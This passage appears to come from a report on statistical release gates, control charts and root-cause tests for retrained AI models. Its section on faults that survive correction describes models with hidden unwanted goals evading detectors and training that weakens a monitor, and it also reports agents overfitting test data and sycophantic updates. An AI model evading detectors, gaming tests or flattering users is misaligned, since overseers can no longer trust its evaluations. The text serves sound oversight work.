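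Under their method, *continual validation*, nobody may alter a proposed version once testing begins. A program then simulates new datasets across many scenarios, all with "no" as the right answer, and counts how often the version answers "yes". It uses this count to calculate an upper confidence bound on the version's error rate. The version goes live only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. The confidence level rises with each update according to the schedule above, with a total budget of 0.5%.

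The chance of ever releasing a version with a true error rate above 4.52% in a tested scenario is therefore at most 0.5%. Even if such a version always answered "yes", the risk for any one decision would be

$$0.0452+0.005\times(1-0.0452)=0.05$$

The test data have to be new because a version can pass a stored benchmark and still be wrong on other data. Sun and colleagues prove this with an extreme example: a version that copies a trusted method's answers on every stored dataset and answers "yes" to everything else. It passes the benchmark and is wrong on every new dataset. Nobody would build this deliberately, but a developer who keeps adjusting an agent to pass the same cases will tend to keep versions that make their errors on other cases.

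They compared five release methods. The language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. Each method had 20 runs per agent, and the table counts the runs in which a version with an error rate above 5% went live.

| Release method | Drug studies | Feature launches |
|---|---|---|
| Release every update | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Release if the agent detects more real effects than before | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
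| Test on a stored set of simulations | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Choose from configurations tested once at the start | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Testing updates only for improvement worked no better than having no test. An agent that says "yes" more readily detects more real effects but also makes more false claims, so its improvement score rises along with its false claims. One version that was released after passing this test had an error rate of 81.7%. TikTok's reward metrics had the same weakness, because hedged rewrites raised them.

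These runs provide less clear evidence against stored benchmarks. If stored and new simulations were equally risky in the drug studies, all four failures would still occur with stored simulations about 5% of the time. In the feature launches, the stored set did very well because all six updates that would have exceeded 5% did so in scenarios it happened to cover. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, so support for the 0.5% limit comes from the proof, not from these runs.

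Continual validation also let improvements through fairly well. Its final agents had 82% and 96% of the power (the ability to detect real effects) of a reference procedure that could look up each version's estimated error rate and power. Choosing from configurations tested at the start reached only 52% and 80%, because that method can't use decision rules invented later. Of the 30 feature-launch updates that continual validation held back, 28 exceeded the 4.52% limit, and the other two were just below it, at 4.34% and 4.35%. A version exactly at the limit almost never passes, however much data the program simulates, because the upper bound is nearly always above the true rate.

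The method needs an unlimited supply of new test cases with known answers, and its guarantee covers only the kinds of cases that were simulated. In the drug studies, the released versions' error rates stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 other scenarios, and the worst was 5.8%. No program can simulate with such certainty what a TikTok user would have wanted to watch. Keeta comes closer to meeting these requirements because it could simulate new customers and orders after each round of training, but it has yet to show that they behave like real ones.

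### Declaring in advance what an update may change

A limit on errors doesn't restrict changes that nobody scores as errors. *Where Did the Update Go* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes that developers declare which inputs an update may affect and then test whether the model's decisions changed on any other inputs.

Suppose the online shop cuts its return period from 30 to 14 days. Before training, it defines the permitted region as "questions about returns" and publishes a hash of the definition, a short code that reveals any later edit to the text. After training, the candidate answers real messages in the background while customers see only the deployed model's replies. A program then compares the two models' decisions on messages outside the region. The update's *leakage* is the share of those messages on which the decisions differ. The test needs no human labels because nobody has to judge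 which decision is better.

A limit on total change would not work here. If 10% of messages are about returns and 60% of those need a new answer, a perfect update changes 6% of all decisions and exceeds a 5% limit.

The test can be cheap. If the two models never disagree outside the region, $n$ messages are enough to show that leakage is below $\varepsilon$, with 95% confidence, once

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\le 0.05$$

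For a limit of 2%, this takes 149 messages. But developers tend to check results as they arrive and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary test unreliable. In a simulation, recalculating an ordinary bound after every five messages wrongly passed 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit. A test designed for continuous checking wrongly passed only 3.3% of them, and it needs only 172 messages when there is no disagreement.

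Usama and Qadir tested the idea mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields, using models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Training Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions changed 22.1% of its medical answers and 9.9% of its other answers. Rerunning the unchanged model with a different batch size changed only 0.7% of answers. Accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong, so the average hid most of the change. Another update was meant to teach the model to file science news under Business, which was always option C in the training examples. Most of the changed answers to unrelated questions moved to C.

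None of the updates trained with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, could pass a 5% leakage limit. Usama and Qadir then added a penalty for departing from the deployed model's answers on unlabelled questions, similar to the one Zhao and colleagues used to keep goblins within one persona. In the medical update, leakage fell to between 1.4% and 3.3%, depending on the penalty's strength. With the stronger penalty, the update typically passed after 475 questions. The penalty also reduced the intended gain in medical accuracy from 2.8 points to between 1.5 and 2.2.

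The method doesn't yet work for open-ended chat. Changing the batch size alone altered the substance of 11% to 21% of replies from unchanged models, and no update passed even a 10% limit. An average can also hide severe damage to a small group of inputs. In one case, an update meant to change certain facts had 5.3% leakage overall but altered about 90% of answers about neighbouring facts.

The guarantee also weakens over a series of updates. If each update may leak 5%, the limits add up to 100% after 20 updates and no longer rule anything out. Comparing the latest model directly with the original is more informative. After four penalized updates to Qwen, the separate bounds added up to 12.0%, while the direct comparison gave a bound of 5.2%.

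### Could a declared range catch reward-neutral drift?

Measuring leakage could catch some problems that an average score misses, because leakage counts changed decisions regardless of their effect on the reward. In the medical update, for example, an average score showed almost nothing wrong.

The shop's drift from branch returns to postal returns would be harder to catch. The program would have to treat "post" and "branch" as different decisions, and the declared region would have to exclude that choice. The shop would also need a fixed anchor, because a rise from 50% to 80% over 20 weeks is only 1.5 points a week, well below a 5% limit. Usama and Qadir compare each model's most probable answer, which stays the same if the probability of "post" for a message rises from 55% to 80%. Sampled replies, by contrast, could differ on up to half the messages by chance alone. The shop would do better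 to compare the shares of the two options over many replies.

Routine retraining poses a more basic difficulty. An update to the return period has a narrow purpose, but TikTok's weekly update may legitimately change any rewrite, so its declared region would be everything. For such a product, it seems more useful to declare what must not change, such as the language of a reply or the return period it states. This means choosing stability metrics before training, and it would miss changes to any habit that nobody thought to list.

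### How a reused test set becomes a target

A test set can influence a series of models even if no model trains on it. Suppose two equally good candidates take the same 559-case test, and one scores higher because its mistakes happen to fall on questions outside the test. That candidate goes live, and the next round of training starts from its weights. After many rounds of this, the deployed model may perform better on those 559 cases than on customers' questions.

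*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a language model that repeatedly revised a program for classifying forest types. Each run had 200 rounds, with up to eight proposed changes per round, all scored on the same 2,000 test cases. In 30 runs where the best-scoring change was the one released, 75 of about 390 releases brought no improvement on separate data. The test set also overstated the total gain by 0.43 percentage points.

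The proposed remedy is to tell the developer only whether a change was released, and to divide the error budget among all possible sequences of decisions. In the experiment, this eliminated the false releases.

Revealing so little limits how far a series of models can adapt to the test. Twenty release-or-hold decisions can turn out in about a million ways (2²⁰), so the test can steer the series towards at most a million different final models. For $n$ test cases and $M$ possible outcomes, *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* uses a limit of this form on the gap between the test score and the true score, which holds with 95% probability:

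$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 5,000 test cases, the limit is 1.9 percentage points for one model chosen in advance and 4.2 points after 20 decisions. These are worst-case figures, and in the paper's experiments, agents searching normally overfitted little. The limit no longer applies once developers can study the individual test cases. When the agents had access to the test data and were told to maximize the score at all costs, their test scores were more than 10% better than their scores on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

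TikTok tests each candidate on a new week of logs, so it doesn't reuse test cases. But it applies the same seven metrics each time, so a fault that none of them measures will go undetected even with new logs.

### Faults that survive repeated correction

Suppose each weekly update has a 5% chance of adding a bad habit that the gate can detect and a 5% chance of adding one that it can't. The gate holds every candidate with a detectable habit. After 20 weeks, the deployed model has no detectable bad habits, but there is a 64% chance that it has at least one undetectable one. The gate doesn't cause these habits, but as updates accumulate, its good results increasingly mean only that any bad habits in the model are ones it can't detect.

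Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal make a stronger version of this argument about AI systems that might develop goals their developers don't want. Developers correct the systems they catch, but some of those later go wrong again in a different way. Because developers never correct the systems they miss, hidden faults become more common over time.

Correcting a fault can also weaken the detector. In a small simulation by Clymer and colleagues, training against a detector's warnings reduced the fault but made the detector slightly less sensitive each time, so the fault could then grow without triggering a warning. When they added a penalty for weakening the detector, the model stayed well behaved.

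Their evidence from real models is mixed. In a quick experiment, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model drifted little, while GPT-4o-mini gave more misaligned answers at first and then fewer. They guess that the hypothesis will prove either inaccurate or harmless.

A model doesn't need goals to end up with flaws that a gate can't detect. TikTok's length penalty, for example, doesn't apply to hedged rewrites of up to 25 tokens, so any hedging that remains is likely to be in rewrites that short. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping at least one check out of both the reward and the gate, such as regularly reading randomly chosen outputs.

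### What strictness costs

A strict gate also holds back real improvements. If a candidate's true gain is twice the test's standard error, an ordinary 5% test releases it 64% of the time. Under the budget schedule above, the same candidate would have only a 4% chance of release as the 20th update. TikTok's weekly gains are small, so a gate this strict could hold back most of its good candidates unless the tests were much larger.

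In the forest-type experiment, splitting the error budget evenly over all 1,600 possible tests in a run prevented false releases, but it allowed only 1.3 releases per run and a total gain of 2.35 points. The method of Sun, Zeng and colleagues gained 7.02 points, partly because it gives about 50 times as much of the budget to the first tests, when large improvements are still easy to find. Releasing the best-scoring change every time gained 7.04 points despite the false releases, which did little lasting harm in this experiment because better updates soon followed.

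Holding candidates also leaves an older model in service while users' interests change. One compromise is to release less often. If four weekly gains add up and the developer tests them together on four weeks of data, the total gain is four times as large as for one week and its standard error is half as large. A weekly gain of half a standard error, which is hard to distinguish from luck, becomes a monthly gain of four standard errors. But users wait longer for improvements, and the new training data come from an older version of the model.

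How strict the release criteria should be depends on how long a mistake would last. A needless hold usually delays improvement by one week, while a bad release does harm until someone notices and reverses it. If the weekly harm and gain are equal and a bad release lasts one week, a candidate is worth releasing whenever it is more likely to help than to harm. If the harm would go unnoticed for ten weeks, the chance of harm has to be below one in eleven. The criteria can therefore be fairly loose for faults that users report within hours, but should be much stricter for slow changes that produce no complaints.

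## Telling a one-off disturbance from a lasting regression

On release day, the developer has only one week's numbers to judge how long a fault would last. Suppose the online shop's new candidate scores two standard deviations below normal on a quality metric, where one standard deviation is the usual week-to-week variation. That score could equally well come from a log full of complaints about a strike or from a broken log that will damage every later version.

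When a weekly number is about two standard deviations low, later weeks can show whether the cause was a one-off disturbance or a lasting regression. The next number should be about normal after a one-off disturbance and about as low again after a lasting regression. If the weekly variation follows a bell curve, a second number that low is about seven times as probable after a lasting regression as after a one-off disturbance. If one such drop in ten usually lasts, a second bad week raises the probability of a lasting regression from 10% to 45%, and a third raises it to 86%. If the drop is half as large, it takes five more bad weeks for the probability to pass 50%.

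This works only if the shop releases the candidate, because a held candidate has no influence on its successor.

### A running total of the evidence

The *cumulative-sum control chart* (CUSUM) adds up small deviations over time. According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The developer converts each week's number into $z_t$, its distance from the normal level in standard deviations, and updates a total:

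$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+z_t-k),\qquad C_0=0$$

The allowance $k$ pulls the total back towards zero in normal weeks. The total can't go below zero, so a run of low values can't offset a later rise. An alarm goes off when the total exceeds a threshold $h$. This total detects increases, and a second one with the sign of $z_t$ reversed detects decreases.

The table shows a single spike of three standard deviations and a steady shift of one, with $k=0.5$ and $h=4$ and no other variation.

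| Week | Spike: deviation | Spike: total | Steady shift: deviation | Steady shift: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |

The spike's total falls back to zero, while the steady shift reaches the threshold in week eight. Bourazas explains that the best allowance is half the size of the shift the developer wants to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, each week's step $z_t-0.5$ is then the natural logarithm of how many times as probable that week's number is with the shift as without it. A total of 4 therefore means the recent weeks' numbers are about 55 times ($e^4$) as probable with a lasting shift as with none.

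Real data also vary by chance. The next table gives the average number of weeks before an alarm. The figures for the two CUSUM charts come from the statistics software company SAS. The last column is for a simpler chart, which raises an alarm when a single week is more than three standard deviations from normal. Its figures come from an online textbook's *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*.

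| Lasting shift (standard deviations) | CUSUM, $h=4$ | CUSUM, $h=5$ | Single-week chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 168 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 4, a chart that tracks both increases and decreases gives a false alarm about once in three years of weekly updates. If the product were retrained every five hours, the chart would give one about every 35 days. Charting several metrics produces more false alarms, just as testing several metrics at a release does. With weekly updates, the chart takes 27 weeks on average to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, which is longer than TikTok's published record.

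Running both kinds of chart, as the textbook recommends, helps distinguish a one-off disturbance from a lasting regression. If one week sets off the single-week chart and the running total then shrinks, the disturbance was probably a one-off. If the total crosses its threshold although no single week looked unusual, the change is probably small and persistent. A spike of more than 4.5 standard deviations sets off both charts at once, so the developer still has to check whether the total then shrinks.

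An alarm also gives a rough date and size for the change. Bourazas estimates that the shift began in the week after the total was last at zero. The textbook's estimate of its size is the total divided by the number of weeks since that zero, plus the allowance. If the total was last zero in week 9 and reaches 4.2 in week 17, the shift probably began around week 10 and is about 1.0 standard deviation (0.5 + 4.2/8). Engineers can then check what changed that week.

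After a repair, the developer can restart the total at half the threshold instead of at zero to detect a failed repair sooner. With $h=5$, this shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 weeks to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 weeks to 430.

### Correlated weeks and moving baselines

These averages assume that each week's chance variation is independent. But a sale or a parcel strike can affect several weeks in a row, and the chart then counts the same disturbance more than once. Bourazas gives an example in which a one-sided chart should produce a false alarm every 200 weeks on average, but produces one every 38 weeks if half of each week's deviation carries over to the next.

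For a retrained model, it is better to chart the weekly difference between its number and an unchanged model's on the same prompts, because a sale or a strike affects both numbers. The standard remedy is to predict each week's number from the previous one and chart the prediction errors, but in this example that would also remove half of any lasting shift after its first week.

This comparison doesn't remove another correlation, which arises because each version inherits the previous version's weights, including any chance changes. An alarm then correctly shows that the outputs have moved, but the cause may be accumulated chance changes rather than a steady push from the reward.

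The developer also has to estimate the normal variation, and an estimate from 20 weeks has a standard error of about 16%. If the true variation is 25% larger than the estimate, the chart with $h=4$ would produce a false alarm about every 44 weeks instead of every 168, according to a formula that Bourazas gives.

A baseline that moves with the model creates the opposite problem, where the chart stops detecting real changes. Suppose the shop compares each week with the average of the previous four, and the metric rises permanently by one standard deviation. The deviations from the baseline are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and then 0, as the baseline catches up. The running total peaks at 0.75 and returns to zero. Target's monitor also uses recent averages as baselines. Nesen and colleagues describe its alarm thresholds as its operators' initial choices, and they haven't yet measured how quickly it detects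 faults or how often it raises false alarms.

### Slow drift and the fixed anchor

Comparing each version with the one before has the same weakness. Suppose replies grow longer each week by a tenth of the normal variation in length. Each weekly comparison shows a deviation of 0.1, which is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the total stays at zero. Against a fixed anchor, the deviations are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. They exceed the allowance from week 6, and the total crosses 4 in week 14.

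Meta's early tests show that a total change can be much clearer than its separate steps. Before Meta launched its chat characters, human judges only narrowly preferred each new version to the previous one. But Nie and colleagues also report that Meta's win rate against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 37.4% for V3 to 46.2% for V7. Four successive versions that each beat the previous one about 52% of the time would produce roughly that improvement. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, so it was a fixed baseline only if Meta used the same dated version throughout.

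### Six tests for finding the cause

A control chart can show that a change persists, but not why. Jiang and colleagues note that a failure in a customer-service system can come from the model, its instructions, a tool, the surrounding software, the simulator, the judge or the servers.

Checking where the bad results are concentrated is a helpful first step. At Target, alerts about related products clustered among rarely bought items in a few categories. Engineers traced them to a calculation error in one step of the recommendation program and fixed it within the same monitoring cycle. The affected items had so little traffic that overall clicks or sales might not have revealed the problem.

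If the cause isn't clear from the pattern, the developer can change one part of the process at a time. The table lists six tests, ordered roughly from those that need the fewest resources to those that need the most. The *parent* is the version whose weights the suspect candidate started from.

| Test | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore stored outputs with today's judge | Scores have changed | The evaluator |
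| Rerun the old weights on stored prompts | Outputs have changed | The serving system or surrounding software |
| Retrain from the same parent on another week's data | Fault disappears | The first week's data, or chance |
| | Fault returns | The reward, the training program or the parent |
| Retrain on the same data with another random seed | Fault disappears | Chance |
| | Fault returns, though another week's data gave a clean model | The first week's data |
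| Retrain without one reward component | Fault shrinks or disappears | That component |
| Roll back to the previous version | Live problem stops | Something in the release |
| | Live problem continues | The evaluator, the servers or the users |

Rescoring the stored replies should come first because a changed judge would distort every later test. It takes little effort, since it requires no new outputs. However, it can miss a change in the judge that affects only new kinds of reply. If the judge now scores lists lower and the old model never wrote any, the stored replies will get the same scores as before.

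Running the old weights can also show whether users have changed. If the old version still gives the same answers to stored prompts but scores worse on this week's prompts, customers are probably asking harder questions. If the old version does as well as before on both sets and only the new version is worse, the retraining caused the drop.

If the gate has held back the candidate, retraining on another week's data requires no extra run, because the next scheduled run starts from the same parent anyway. TikTok's three clean follow-ups were tests of this kind. If the candidate has gone live, the developer has to go back to the parent's weights and do an extra run.

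After a clean result, the cause could still be either an unusual week or bad luck in training. The random seed determines the order of the examples and which outputs the model samples, so a new seed gives a different model from the same data. One rerun is weak evidence because a random fault can recur by chance. If faults occur at random in 15% of runs, as stability violations did at TikTok, one rerun will repeat the fault 15% of the time, and two reruns will both repeat it about 2% of the time.

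If the fault appears with other data and other seeds, its cause must be something the runs have in common. Training from an older parent model can show whether the fault was already in the inherited weights. If the fault appears in that run too, the reward and the training program are the most likely causes.

To test a reward component, the developer trains two candidates that differ only in that component, as Wen and colleagues did with TikTok's length penalty. The comparison should use metrics that don't include the component. Repeating both training runs with several seeds shows whether the difference is larger than chance variation.

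Removing components one at a time can mislead when they interact. In the invented example of flattery in ChatGPT, only two changes together made training favour flattery, so undoing either one would make it look like the sole cause. But if either of two components is enough to cause a fault, removing just one will change nothing. Testing every combination of three components takes eight training runs.

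A rollback is the most disruptive test because users lose the release's improvements too. It is also less precise, since a release may change the prompt and software as well as the weights. Recovery after a rollback can also be a coincidence, because a better week usually follows an unusually bad one. Rolling back a random tenth of users and comparing them with the rest over the same days avoids that problem.

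If the model is causing serious harm, the developer should roll back before running the other tests, and keep the faulty weights, the logs and the random seed so that those tests remain possible.

### How developers found the causes

The table compares the main cases. Taobao is missing because its developers reported no failure.

| Case | First sign | Time to detection | Test that identified the cause | Persistence | Repair |
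|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: longer rewrites | Length and cut-offs rose | Exact time not reported; growth lasted several weeks | Engineers read the rewrites | Grew until the repair | Length penalty |
| TikTok: three held candidates | A stability metric out of bounds | Before release | Not reported | Absent from the next candidate | None; the gate held them |
| TikTok: March upgrade | Two reward metrics moved in opposite directions | Same week | Not reported; the timing matched the upgrade | One week in the weekly differences | Not reported |
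| Meta: V12 | User and internal win rates diverged | Not reported; the live test took a week | Not reported | Gains resumed with V13, six weeks later | Limit on win rates |
| Cursor: broken tool calls | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Broken calls became negative examples |
| Cursor: too many questions | Fewer edits | Not reported | Not reported | Duration not reported | New reward function |
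| OpenAI: flattery | Testers' doubts, then complaints | Two days after the rollout ended | Not reported | A milder form survived the rollback | Rollback, then a sycophancy score in training |
| OpenAI: goblins | Complaints about tone and a researcher's observation | Soon after GPT-5.1; the cause took about four more months | Comparison of rewards with and without creature words | At least three models | Reward removed and examples filtered |
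| Keeta: V1 | Satisfaction fell further behind GPT-5.4's | Not reported; V1 served for one week | Not reported | Gap narrowed with V2; possibly chance | V2 trained on V1's failures |
| Anthropic: server faults | Users' complaints | Complaints rose sharply 24 days after the first fault | Engineers traced three separate faults | Until each repair | Fixes and rollbacks of serving software |
| Anthropic: Claude Code | Users' complaints | Not reported; repairs took 4 to 34 days | For one of three changes, removal of prompt lines one at a time | Until each repair | Two changes reversed and a bug fixed |

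Few of these developers report an experiment that isolated the cause. Anthropic's engineers ran one by removing single lines from the prompt. TikTok's paired training runs tested only the repair. None of the companies reports retraining a suspect candidate with another random seed.

The evidence is weakest for the problems that went away. TikTok found no recurrence after its three holds or its March upgrade, so it had little reason to do more training runs. Calling these disturbances one-off therefore relies on a few weeks without a recurrence. The faults with better-established causes mostly lasted until someone fixed them.

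The table probably makes detection look faster than it usually is, because it can include only faults that somebody noticed. Flattery annoyed people within days, but a slow loss of variety in search suggestions might never produce a complaint.

### Do monitoring tools work?

Many companies sell tools that promise to detect such problems, but there is little published evidence of how well they work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including 37 academic publications and 57 other items such as tool websites and preprints. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported an offline or controlled one, and only nine reported a test in live production.

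The evidence is especially thin for generative AI. Of the 50 sources that covered it, 46 came from outside the academic literature, including 33 tool websites. One vendor claims that more than 4,000 teams use its product, but popularity doesn't show that the product detects faults. A lack of published tests doesn't show that the tools fail either, since vendors may have tested them privately.

Tools also help more with noticing a change than with explaining it. Naveed and colleagues found that difficulty in locating faults was the most common complaint, appearing in 31 of 94 sources, but only a few sources directly addressed it. Eighteen offered ways to measure drift, yet separating a real shift from seasonal change and noise remained an open problem. None covered the whole path from data preparation through the model and servers to the application. A tool that monitors only the model can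 therefore miss a fault such as Claude Code's lost reasoning, which arose in the software around the model.

Naveed and colleagues recommend deliberately introducing known faults and measuring how quickly a monitor detects and locates them. Developers of retrained models could do this without exposing users to the faults. TikTok, for example, already has a verbose candidate, the one trained without the length penalty. It could train a series of such candidates, each slightly more verbose than the last, and send them through the release gate to measure how much added verbosity the gate allows.
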